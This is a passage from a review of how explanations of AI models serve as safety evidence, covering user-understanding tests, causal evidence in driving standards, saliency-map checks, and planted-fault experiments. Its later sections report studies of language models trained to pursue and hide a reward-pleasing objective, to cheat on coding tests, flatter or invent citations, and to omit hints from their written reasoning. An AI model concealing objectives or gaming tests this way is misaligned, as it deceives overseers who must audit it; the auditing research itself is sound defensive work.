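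The context also limits how much an explanation should contain. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, advise less detail in an emergency, because people may need the time to avert the danger. They illustrate their proposed robot design with a rover that inspects drums of nuclear waste. Its operator might ask why it went to one place instead of another. A safety inspector might ask why it cannot go to a certain place, and the rover would internally test an instruction to go there and report that the place is too close to a drum. The inspector can use this question to check a safety rule before anyone is in danger, so answering it could become a separate requirement. For the hard limit, the ventilator team could similarly require the adviser to state which examination findings are missing whenever it withholds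 a "ready" result.

### Testing whether the recipient has understood

People can be confident that they understood an explanation and still be wrong, so several studies from 2026 measure understanding separately from people's opinion of it. In *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), participants answered two multiple-choice questions about each explanation after it had disappeared from the screen, then rated how well they had understood it. The questions therefore partly tested memory, which would be appropriate for a clinician who has to remember the advice on the way to another bed, but less so for one who can keep looking at the screen.

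*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) describes three kinds of question. Fact questions test whether people remember terms, simulation questions ask them to predict what the system will do, and articulation questions ask them to explain it in their own words. Multiple-choice answers can overstate understanding, because people may guess or recognise an answer they could not have produced. The paper found no shared guidelines for writing such questionnaires, so results from different studies may not be comparable.

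Simulation questions are useful when a person has to anticipate a model's mistakes. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw a curve with a heatmap of the parts that mattered to an AI system, and predicted how the system would classify the curve. They saw the correct answer after each prediction in training but not in the test. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the system used. A test like this can show that someone has learned to predict a model, but even a person who predicts its wrong advice perfectly could still follow it.

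A test should also check for the misunderstanding that could cause harm. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) asked participants ten questions about an AI system's predictions for two new credit applicants, including whether a given factor was the most important for all applicants. This question can identify people who treat an explanation of one case as an explanation of the whole model. A clinician could make the same mistake by seeing that sedation mattered most for one patient and assuming that it always does.

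For the ventilator adviser, a fair test would use unfamiliar patients and include cases where clinicians should reject the advice. The team could ask clinicians what the adviser would have reported if the breathing trial had failed, which reading looks wrong, and what they would do next. The last question comes closest to item E. The team should also give the same cases to clinicians who see the advice without the explanation, because experienced staff might find the planted errors without it.

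The number of participants affects how reliable the test result is. If only 70% of intensive-care clinicians could meet the standard in the third requirement, there would still be about a 4% chance that at least 18 in a random group of 20 would meet it. If 90% could, there would be about a one-in-three chance that fewer than 18 would meet it. A larger group would reduce both kinds of error, but intensive-care clinicians have little time for tests.

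The person who approves the system needs a different test from the person who uses it. Barrett and colleagues propose one for people who decide whether to release or deploy advanced AI systems. The decision-maker must reason through the safety case, explain it in their own words, predict how it would change if the evidence were weaker, challenge it, and say how it could be revised. In one exercise, they respond to a plausible but flawed argument from an automated system, and in another, they defend the safety case without automated help.

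They also keep a register of what they do not understand, recording how well they grasp each point and whether their decision depends on it. A hospital manager may reasonably rely on a specialist to understand how DeepLIFT calculates its scores. But the approval should wait if the manager does not know whether the adviser was tested on patients like the hospital's own. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of this kind but had not yet given them to anyone, so it is not known whether people who pass them make safer decisions.

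## Whether an explanation is the right kind of evidence

An explanation can be faithful to a model and clear to its reader, yet fail to support the claim a safety team needs to make. Suppose engineers have to show how glare leads an automated car out of its lane. They run SHAP, which ranks the inputs by influence and puts image brightness first. Even an accurate ranking would not show whether glare hid the lane markings or made the car misjudge a bend, so it is the wrong type of evidence. A diagram in which glare hides the markings and the car then drifts would be the right type, but of poor quality if the markings had been visible all along.

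Priyadershi and colleagues call this mismatch the "evidence-type gap" and argue that safety standards require a chain of causes at several stages of development. Their argument depends on distinguishing statistical questions from causal ones.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels. Association concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another, written P(y | x). Intervention concerns what happens if someone changes something, written P(y | do(x)). A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. Information from one level cannot by itself answer a question at a higher level.

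For example, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, consider a car's camera-based detector whose performance depends on the light, while the weather affects both the light and the detector. The figures below are invented, and each image contains one object.

| Conditions | Images | Objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and bright | 400 | 16 (4%) |
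| Clear and dim | 100 | 2 (2%) |
| Rainy and bright | 100 | 12 (12%) |
| Rainy and dim | 400 | 40 (10%) |

Overall, the detector misses 28 of 500 objects in bright images (5.6%) and 42 of 500 in dim ones (8.4%). An engineer who knew only this association might decide to brighten every image. But in both kinds of weather, the detector does worse in bright images. They look better overall because most of them come from clear days. Brightening an image does not stop the rain, so the engineer should weight each miss rate by how common that weather is:

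P(miss | do(bright)) = 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 8%

P(miss | do(dim)) = 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 6%

So the intervention has the opposite effect to the one the association suggests. The calculation assumes that only weather affects both light and detection. Pearl points out that in a diagram of this shape, the data cannot confirm or refute that assumption, so engineers have to justify it from what they know about cameras and roads.

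Gansch and colleagues designed a brightness correction twice, using their own illustrative figures rather than data from a real system. The design based on association raised the share of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%, while the design based on intervention lowered it to 5.39%. The differences are small, but in this example an engineer who mistook association for intervention would have made the detector worse.

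If the camera missed a particular cyclist in bright rain, a counterfactual question is whether it would have detected that cyclist had the image been dimmer. The rates of 12% and 10% are averages, so they cannot answer this for one cyclist. An engineer can investigate by dimming the stored image and running the model again. This is easier than in medicine, where nobody can go back and withhold a drug from a patient who has already taken it.

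*Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) reports an objection by Maudlin that Pearl's scheme does not clearly separate its two higher levels, intervention and counterfactuals, because the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning. This matters little for the argument about SHAP, which relies on the distinction between association and intervention.

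### The causal clauses in the automotive standards

Priyadershi and colleagues drew on four publications. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448 deals with hazards from functions that work as built but are not good enough, such as a camera that cannot see through fog. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both to machine learning. The fourth is AMLAS, the assurance process described earlier.

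*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as part of a shift in attention from how developers implement a system to their data and tools. The standard assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for the AI component. The paper says this assumption does not hold for level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves but need a person ready to take over.

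The strongest support for causal evidence is in ISO/PAS 8800. Clause 6.7.1 describes a chain in which a triggering condition, such as glare, activates a fault or a weakness in the system's abilities. This leads to an error in the AI component, which can spread through the rest of the system. Clauses 13.3.1 to 13.3.3 require developers to identify these errors, faults and weaknesses in their safety analysis. Developers may use causal Bayesian networks (diagrams of causes with probabilities), listed in clause 13.4.3, and counterfactual analysis, listed in clause 9.5.4, but neither listing requires them to.

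### Scoring six methods against 19 criteria

Priyadershi and colleagues turned the requirements in the publications into 19 criteria. Four apply to hazard identification. An explanation should contain a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour, give the size of the effect, separate that effect from common causes such as weather, and list the triggering conditions. Another four apply to incident investigation. The explanation should locate the fault, distinguish the root cause from its symptoms, establish whether the trigger was already known, and help update the safety case.

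They then asked whether each method's output could meet each criterion in principle, setting aside how well the method was applied. A structural causal model, which represents each variable as a function of its causes, satisfies the criterion for a directed path because it consists of arrows from causes to effects. A counterfactual explanation partly satisfies it by showing one path at a time, and SHAP does not satisfy it.

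| Method | Output | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Diagram of causes with equations | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | An outcome traced back to its causes | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | A change that would alter the output | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | Ranked list of inputs | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Language trace | The model's stated action, target and reason | 3 | 9 | 7 |
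| Grad-CAM | Heat map over an image | 2 | 3 | 14 |

Each "satisfies" is worth two points, each "partly satisfies" one, and each failure none. For every life-cycle stage, the researchers compared the better of the two causal methods (structural causal models and causal tracing) with the best of the other four:

gap = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / (2 × number of criteria)

In the hazard identification stage, the structural causal model scored the maximum of 8, and the best non-causal method, counterfactual explanation, scored 3. The gap is (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5%. Priyadershi and colleagues call a stage "causal-necessary" if the gap is at least 30%.

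| Life-cycle stage | Criteria | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | Causal methods necessary (62.5%) |
| Safety requirements | 2 | Tie |
| Data management | 3 | Causal methods necessary (50%) |
| Model development | 1 | Language trace scores higher |
| Model verification | 2 | Tie |
| Monitoring in use | 3 | Tie |
| Incident investigation | 4 | Causal methods necessary (50%) |

Classifying counterfactual explanations as non-causal does not inflate the result for hazard identification, though it may look odd because they share a name with the highest level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. They are the strongest non-causal type for hazard identification, so moving them to the causal group could not shrink the gap between the two groups.

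Priyadershi and colleagues tested how robust their verdicts were. The same three stages qualify at any threshold above zero and up to 50%. They still qualify if any one score changes by one step, such as from "satisfies" to "partly satisfies". The smallest gaps after such a change are 50% for hazard identification, 37.5% for incident investigation and 33% for data management.

But another rater might well disagree about more than one score. If a rater lowered the structural causal model's score at a stage by one point and raised its best competitor's by one, the gap would fall to 37.5% for hazard identification, which would still qualify, but to 25% for incident investigation and 17% for data management, which would not.

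### What the driving pilot found

The scores describe what each method could produce, so Priyadershi and colleagues tested what SHAP, a structural causal model and language traces did produce for one automated-driving model. They used one clean and 39 disturbed versions of each of the 1,996 driving clips mentioned earlier, which gave 79,840 rows of data. The seven kinds of disturbance were brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor.

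Search algorithms inferred the causal model's arrows from statistical dependence in the data, on ten different random splits. In all ten, the model contained paths from brightness, darkness and noise to a deviation in the car's trajectory, but none from fog, motion blur, rain or a blocked sensor. Loosening the test's significance level from 0.01 to 0.05 recovered the path from fog, but the other three were still missing at 0.10.

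A much simpler comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed effects for all seven, so the missing arrows were errors in the fitted model. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute the three persistent errors to the statistical test, which performed poorly because the effects were fairly small and at least 92% of the values recorded for each of these disturbances were zero.

They also trained a system to identify which disturbance was responsible from signals further down the chain. It was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always guessed the most common answer (30.8%). This is a poor result for incident investigation, one of the stages where they consider causal methods necessary. An investigator has to work backwards from a crash to its cause, and the system could not do that even in a controlled test.

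SHAP had a different weakness, which was that it explained a second model that predicted the size of the trajectory deviation and accounted for only about 12% of the variation. In one clip, the car approached a stop signal slowly in an artificially brightened scene, and its planned trajectory changed greatly. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the inputs. Priyadershi and colleagues use the clip to illustrate evidence of the wrong type, but the quality of the evidence was also a problem, because SHAP might have ranked brightness higher with a better predictor.

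The language trace did not change in that clip. Priyadershi and colleagues had selected the clip from "silent failures", in which the stated reason stays the same while the end of the planned path moves by more than a metre. The clip is therefore no evidence against traces in general. A fairer test is the quarter of disturbed rows with the largest deviations. Some part of the trace changed in 48.4% of those rows, so a monitor that relied on changes in the trace would have missed about half of them.

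A companion study makes traces look more reliable than this. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model that gives a reason for its plan, such as a braking vehicle ahead. The average trajectory deviation was 21.8 metres when a disturbance changed the stated reason and 4.1 metres when it did not. This measure combines differences along the whole planned path, so it is not the distance the car would have ended up off course. The correlation between changed reasons and deviation was 0.99 across the averages for eight types and strengths of disturbance, but 0.53 across individual clips. The lower figure is the relevant one because a monitor has to judge individual moments on the road.

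### When a simple experiment is causal evidence

Priyadershi and colleagues accept that the simple comparison outperformed their causal model. They reply that correlational methods can still be used for screening, to suggest possible triggers and help a team decide what to investigate first. SHAP, for example, ranked the active disturbance among its top five inputs in 52.9% of the silent failures they examined. They object only to presenting such results as the main causal evidence in a safety case.

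This is sensible advice about SHAP, but they wrongly put the clean-versus-disturbed comparison in the same category. They chose the disturbances, applied them to the clips and measured what changed. Pearl says that researchers can estimate the effects of interventions from randomised experiments, though not from passive observation. Applying a disturbance to a copy of the same clip is at least as well controlled, since nothing else about the scene differs. The comparison therefore measures how large an effect the intervention has. It does not show the steps between fog on the lens and a change in trajectory, which a causal model could add.

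The description of SHAP as purely associational is also open to dispute. SHAP has to estimate what a model would output if it did not know some of the inputs, and there are two ways to do this. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare them using a model with two inputs that are always equal in the data, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model copies the first input and ignores the second:

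f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. The average output is ½, so SHAP divides the difference of ½ between the inputs. One version fills in the unknown input with values that usually accompany the known one. Learning that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is also 1, so each input gets ¼, even though the model never uses x₂. The other version sets x₂ to 1 and lets x₁ vary as it usually does. The average output does not change, so x₂ gets nothing and x₁ gets the full ½.

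Janzing and colleagues show that the second version measures the effect of intervening on the model's inputs. They recommend it, and SHAP's software for tree-based models later adopted it. They stress that it measures what causes the model's output, not what causes events in the world. In the ventilator example, changing the recorded ventilator mode shows how the adviser's output would change, but not how the patient would respond to a different mode.

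SHAP can therefore provide some causal information about a model, but not a causal chain. SHAP or a direct test can give a developer the right type of evidence about whether a model depends on an input, but showing how a weakness spreads through a vehicle requires a different type.

### Which sense of "cause" the standards use

Priyadershi and colleagues say they read "causal" in the standards in Pearl's sense, rather than the everyday engineering sense of a well-reasoned account. They acknowledge that other readings would produce criteria that favour causal methods less. Five of the 19 criteria formalise what they think the clauses imply rather than closely following the text. These are the criteria for the size of the effect, the separation of common causes, and the distinction between root cause and symptom, along with two of the three for data management. Without those two, the verdict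 on data management would depend on a single criterion.

Engineers traced chains of causes long before Pearl introduced his notation. A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to the combinations of events that could produce it. Gansch and colleagues report that ISO 21448 recommends STPA and cause tree analysis, a version of fault tree analysis, together with statistics on how often triggering conditions occur. A team could use these to describe a directed chain without applying any explanation method to the model. The conclusion that causal methods are "necessary" therefore holds only among the six methods compared, and only if one of them has to supply the whole chain. A safety case can instead combine a fault tree with experiments on the model.

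However, fault trees are not enough for every system. They assume that basic events are independent, and Gansch and colleagues object that road conditions often are not. Dense traffic, for example, makes it more likely that one vehicle hides another. In their illustrative perception system, accounting for this dependence raised the estimated importance of hidden objects by about 30% compared with the fault tree. They work at Bosch and two German research institutes, so their case for causal models independently supports the general idea, but they did not test the 19 criteria.

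They also prefer to have experts draw the model's arrows and to use data only for the probabilities, because an expert can defend a proposed cause more convincingly than a search algorithm can. In the driving pilot, the researchers had added the fog themselves, so they knew that a deviation in trajectory could not have caused it. They could have drawn an arrow from fog to trajectory and used the data to estimate its strength.

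Even a correct model of this kind would give a developer only part of the explanation they need. It is fitted to test results, so it describes the conditions in which the car goes wrong. It might show that darkness changes the trajectory without showing which features the network stopped detecting or what the network learned in training. That is enough to keep the car off unlit roads, but to repair the network, a developer would have to examine it and its training data.

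The scores need an outside check. Priyadershi and colleagues all work for NVIDIA, which supplied the driving data and the model in the pilot. They say that the criteria and verdicts do not depend on any NVIDIA product, and nothing in the scoring obviously favours one. Self-scoring is the more serious weakness, because the same people interpreted the clauses and decided which methods satisfied them. They plan to have two or three outside raters score the methods independently, and have promised to downgrade any verdict that the raters dispute. No independent replication is known, so the verdicts remain one team's interpretation.

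### What driving researchers have used

Priyadershi and colleagues also claim that researchers mostly use the wrong methods. They rely partly on *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 84 papers and sorted their methods by use: models that people can read directly, simple imitations of opaque models, monitors that check an opaque model's output, by-products such as heat maps, and readable methods for generating difficult test scenarios. Only five of the papers dealt with test scenarios.

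Priyadershi and colleagues say the review found that SHAP was the most common method, but the review's summary of imitation models lists SHAP or a variant for only three papers. Heat maps and attention scores (the weights that some networks give to parts of their input) appear far more often. Current practice still falls short, because heat maps, like SHAP, contain no chain of causes, and Grad-CAM did worse than SHAP against the criteria.

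They also say that structural causal models appear nowhere in the review. This may be true of the exact technique, but the review includes several driving systems built on Bayesian networks. It also describes CEMA, which simulates alternative versions of a traffic scene to find out what caused a car's decision. Its developers tested its explanations with more than 200 people online. So causal reasoning was uncommon in this research but not absent. The review covers papers found in a September 2023 search, before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, so it cannot show how developers responded to that standard.

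Kuznietsov and colleagues are at least as concerned about quality, and warn that SHAP values, attention scores and heat maps are often inconsistent and sometimes wrong. Attention scores can look plausible without being faithful, and researchers have sometimes been able to change them without changing the model's output. A team that treated high attention to a pedestrian as the reason a car braked could be wrong about both the type of evidence and its content. Kuznietsov and colleagues recommend layers of independent methods that check one another, so that one may catch a fault another missed.

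### Causal explanation after an accident

Accident investigators have the clearest need for counterfactuals. Pearl compares counterfactuals with the "but for" test, in which a civil court asks whether the injury would probably have happened without the defendant's action. After a collision, an investigator might similarly ask whether the car would have stopped without the glare.

*2.8 Explainability*, University of York guidance by Omeiza and Kunze, cites a recommendation by Britain's National Physical Laboratory that investigators should be able to query automated vehicles after an incident, and that the vehicles should store key data from before, during and after it. Omeiza and Kunze do not describe an investigation that used a causal model, and neither do Priyadershi and colleagues or Gansch and colleagues. The case for using causal models in real investigations therefore rests on argument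 and laboratory tests.

The clip of the car at the stop signal illustrates one difficulty. The brightness disturbance was available to the causal model in the test records because the researchers had labelled it, but there would be no such label after a real collision. The component that had to learn what was abnormal identified a later symptom instead of the disturbance.

An investigator with the stored images could test the effect of glare directly by reducing it and running the driving model again. If the car then planned to stop, glare would be a likely cause of its original decision. The edited image would have to resemble the same street without glare, since careless editing could change the result. Some driving models include a random element, so the same images can produce different plans. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random numbers to the same starting point before each clean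 and disturbed run, so that chance could not account for the difference. Besides the images and the model version, an investigator would need that starting point, or would have to repeat both runs many times.

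## Whether explanations help developers find faults

In the driving pilot, the researchers knew what had gone wrong because they had added the fog to the clips themselves. To test whether explanations help developers, researchers can likewise train a model to have a known fault, give its explanations to people or an algorithm, and count how often these reviewers find the fault.

Tests of whether explanations help developers find faults need sound models as well as faulty ones, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault. The share of sound models that reviewers wrongly reject matters as much as the share of faulty ones they catch. A control group should see only the models' predictions, since people may notice a fault without any explanation.

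The asthma and COVID-19 cases show that explanations can expose real faults, but nobody knows how many other faults the readers of those explanations missed. Researchers can count missed faults when they plant the faults themselves.

### Randomisation checks on saliency maps

A simpler test is to check whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map hardly changes in either test, it cannot be showing what the original network learned.

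Plain gradient maps, which score each pixel by how much a small change to it would change the output, passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient method that discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training.

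Integrated Gradients multiplies a kind of averaged gradient by the pixel values, which copies the shapes in the picture into the map. In one example, a bird was still recognisable in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, so an engineer judging by eye could easily have accepted the map. But many scores had switched between positive and negative, and their rank correlation with the original scores had dropped to about zero almost immediately.

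Other researchers have since repeated these checks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT, the method Jia and colleagues used on the ventilator model, does respond to randomised weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the checks to models that locate objects in a scene.

Passing the randomisation test rules out only one way an explanation method can be wrong, but researchers sometimes read more into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly after randomisation, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test cannot establish that, because a method that turned a network's weights into a meaningless pattern would also give a completely different map when the weights changed. Failing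 the test is still a good reason to reject a method.

### Planted shortcuts in image models

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran the full experiment with planted faults. In one task, networks estimated the maturity of a child's bones from a hand X-ray. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. Other networks learned from images with a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

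To confirm that a network had learned a shortcut, they added the tag to images that the network had put in other classes. They called the network faulty if it moved more than 85% of these images to the tag's class, and sound if it moved fewer than 10% for any of the three signals. This check needs no explanation method, but it requires someone to know about the tag.

They then measured how similar each heat map was to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The faulty bone network's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, so they did highlight the tag. But the sound network's maps of the same tagged images scored between 0.46 and 0.61, although that network did not use the tag. For dog photographs, plain gradient maps matched the ideal better when the network was sound (0.76) than when it was faulty (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore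 weak evidence that a model relies on it.

Guided Backpropagation scored highest at pointing to the tag in the faulty network, but it also produced some of the strongest false alarms. This may be because it outlines edges, including those of a tag, regardless of what the model has learned, as its failure in the earlier randomisation tests suggests.

The concept-based method TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and was less prone to false alarms. It did not reliably detect the blur even when they supplied it as a concept. When they supplied only medical concepts, the scores for the faulty and sound networks were too similar to tell apart.

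Influential training examples carried a different risk, because a common quality measure could make the faulty network look more trustworthy. The measure counts how many influential examples share the test image's class. For a tagged image, the faulty network's most influential examples were more often tagged too, and all the tagged examples belonged to one class.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

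| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (an averaged gradient map) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the shortcut is unknown, but their figures are slightly more encouraging. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the faulty model's rating by a point compared with no explanation, and left the sound model's rating unchanged. The faulty model's median rating was still 3, which is neutral and would probably not stop a release. Influential examples seem to have made people doubt both models equally.

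*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It also compares explanations of faulty and sound models, using a measure designed for every type of explanation. Such a comparison can show that the explanations contain signs of the fault, but a developer usually has no sound version of the model to compare.

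A suspected shortcut is easier to find because the developer knows what to test. They can choose images that contain the tag, look at the explanation for the class that the tag predicts, and then remove the tag to see whether the output changes. If nobody suspects the tag, the developer has to come across a tagged image by chance. If one image in a hundred has a tag, a developer who looks at 20 randomly chosen heat maps has about an 18% chance of seeing a tagged image, and would need 230 maps for a 90% chance. They must then realise that the highlighted tag matters. Blur is even harder to find, because a heat map can highlight the background without showing what is wrong with it.

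### Auditing a language model for a hidden objective

More recent experiments plant faults in language models. Developers often train these models using a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings of answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) wrote documents claiming that reward models have 52 strange preferences, such as rating recipes more highly if they contain chocolate, and trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents.

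The researchers then rewarded the model for acting on 47 of these preferences. It began to act on the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly, not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective when questioned.

Four teams who knew nothing about the objective investigated the model.

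| Team | Access | Total working hours before the key discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No discovery after more than 70 |

A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to be active for a recognisable kind of text. Unlike TCAV, it does not require anyone to define concepts first, so it could in principle expose a fault that nobody suspects. The single researcher in Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One was about biases in reward models, and it led the researcher to the planted documents.

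This result is impressive, but the training data probably mattered more than the analysis of the network. Team 3 had the weights but did not use them. It wrote the opening words of the model's answers, such as a promise not to mention something, and noticed that the continuations referred to reward models. It was about to search the data for that term when another search turned up a planted document. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning could have replaced Team 1's method, although sparse autoencoders did better in some other uses.

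Unlike the other teams, Team 4 also came from outside Anthropic and had neither the weights nor the data. The planted documents made up only one in 10,000 of those in the main collection, but they described the fault in plain words, which real training data rarely does. For example, no document in the ventilator records would state that staff change the ventilator mode after deciding to extubate.

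All four teams had the same faulty model, so the game measured only whether they found a real fault. The teams also followed some false leads. Two, for example, investigated why the model treated the year as 2025, which had nothing to do with its objective.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that audits of this kind take a lot of researchers' time and that nobody can tell whether an audit has caught everything. Automated auditors can reduce the time needed, and they can repeat an experiment many times, which human teams cannot do once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a public copy of the test model so that others could try their own techniques on it.

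The largest test of automated auditing among these successors used 56 models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattery, invented citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They varied how they planted the behaviour and how they trained the model to hide it. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

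The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using conversation alone. The most effective added tool wrote many varied openings and had the target model continue them as raw text, raising the rate to 58.0%. Tools that examined the target's internal activity helped less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, made no real difference on another group, and did slightly worse than conversation alone on models with stronger training in concealment.

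Internal analysis helped find some faults. One group of models was biased against regulating AI. The investigator noticed this in one of 16 attempts through conversation and in eight of 16 with sparse autoencoders, but in 15 of 16 with a tool that produced varied openings for the model's answers.

The tools did not always lead the investigator to the right conclusion, even when they revealed relevant evidence. One planted behaviour was to cheat on programming problems by writing code that works only for the known test cases. Sparse autoencoders found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles. Another tool, which altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, led some models to confess to faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. Higher rates are possible, since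 Haiku 4.5 was a fairly small model and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to use the tools better.

The larger gap in *AuditBench* is that all 56 models had a planted behaviour, so it could not test how often investigators report faults in sound models. An investigator that must submit ten guesses would submit ten about a sound model too. The results are useful for comparing tools, but a developer cannot use them to judge how much to trust a reported fault.

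### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a post hoc explanation, these steps can influence the answer, but the model may also reach it by another route. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the path from the question to the answer goes through the written steps, and unfaithful when it can bypass them.

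*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets several conditions for faithful reasoning, including that the steps affect the answer and that they disclose every critical cause. A developer looking for faults needs the second condition, completeness, more than the first, because the cause that the text omits may be the shortcut.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to exam questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that, on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

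Newer results vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and differences in training predicted it better than model size did. Three automatic methods of scoring the text gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases, so small differences between models mean little.

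*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its working but not in the answer shown to the user. In 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither. A developer who logs only final answers would therefore miss most mentions of the hint. These percentages are close to Young's, but both studies used 12 open models and a similar number of cases, so they may share data.

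Even high acknowledgement rates may not hold for the faults developers most need to find. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A shortcut resembles a helpful hint because it gives the right answer on the training data.

The hint test is limited because it needs models that follow hints and uses questions that a model can often answer without writing anything down. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) instead inserts errors into the written steps and checks whether they carry through to what follows. It finds that the causal role of the steps depends on how difficult the task is. Low acknowledgement of hints on multiple-choice questions therefore does not prove that the reasoning is equally unreliable on a long calculation.

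Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, test faithfulness by removing internal concepts that are active both when the model reasons in writing and when it answers directly, then measuring how far the probability of the answer falls. They conclude that a resemblance between the written reasoning and the model's internal activity is not enough to establish faithfulness, and that researchers have to intervene on that activity. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that existing tests depend on particular tasks, and that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve it on another.

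If a model's reasoning mentions a suspicious factor, a developer has a good lead and can remove the factor and run the model again. The developer learns much less when the reasoning mentions nothing suspicious. According to a discussion of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, the original Anthropic research also concluded that reading the reasoning is a promising way to notice unwanted behaviour but cannot rule it out.

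### What certification experts use explanations for

Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, interviewed 15 experts who knew about both explanation methods and AI certification. The experts valued explanations for finding errors and bias, checking during development that a model was plausible, and understanding the data. Explanations also helped AI specialists talk to subject-matter experts. Many of the interviewees' projects had still failed because the intended readers could not understand the explanations or had no time for them.

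The experts often chose SHAP because it is free and easy to use, even though they knew about the criticisms of it. They disagreed on whether explanations should count towards certification. Some expected explanations to make little difference. Others, especially those who had used them successfully, wanted them as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and human inspection. No expert's experience suggested that explanations could provide assurance on their own.

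The experts had doubts partly because different methods can give different explanations of the same decision, and some methods give different results when an engineer runs them twice. Almost all of the experts also thought that explainability could not be truly measured, at least not without user studies. Participants in the later Daimler Truck study had similar trouble with explainability requirements.

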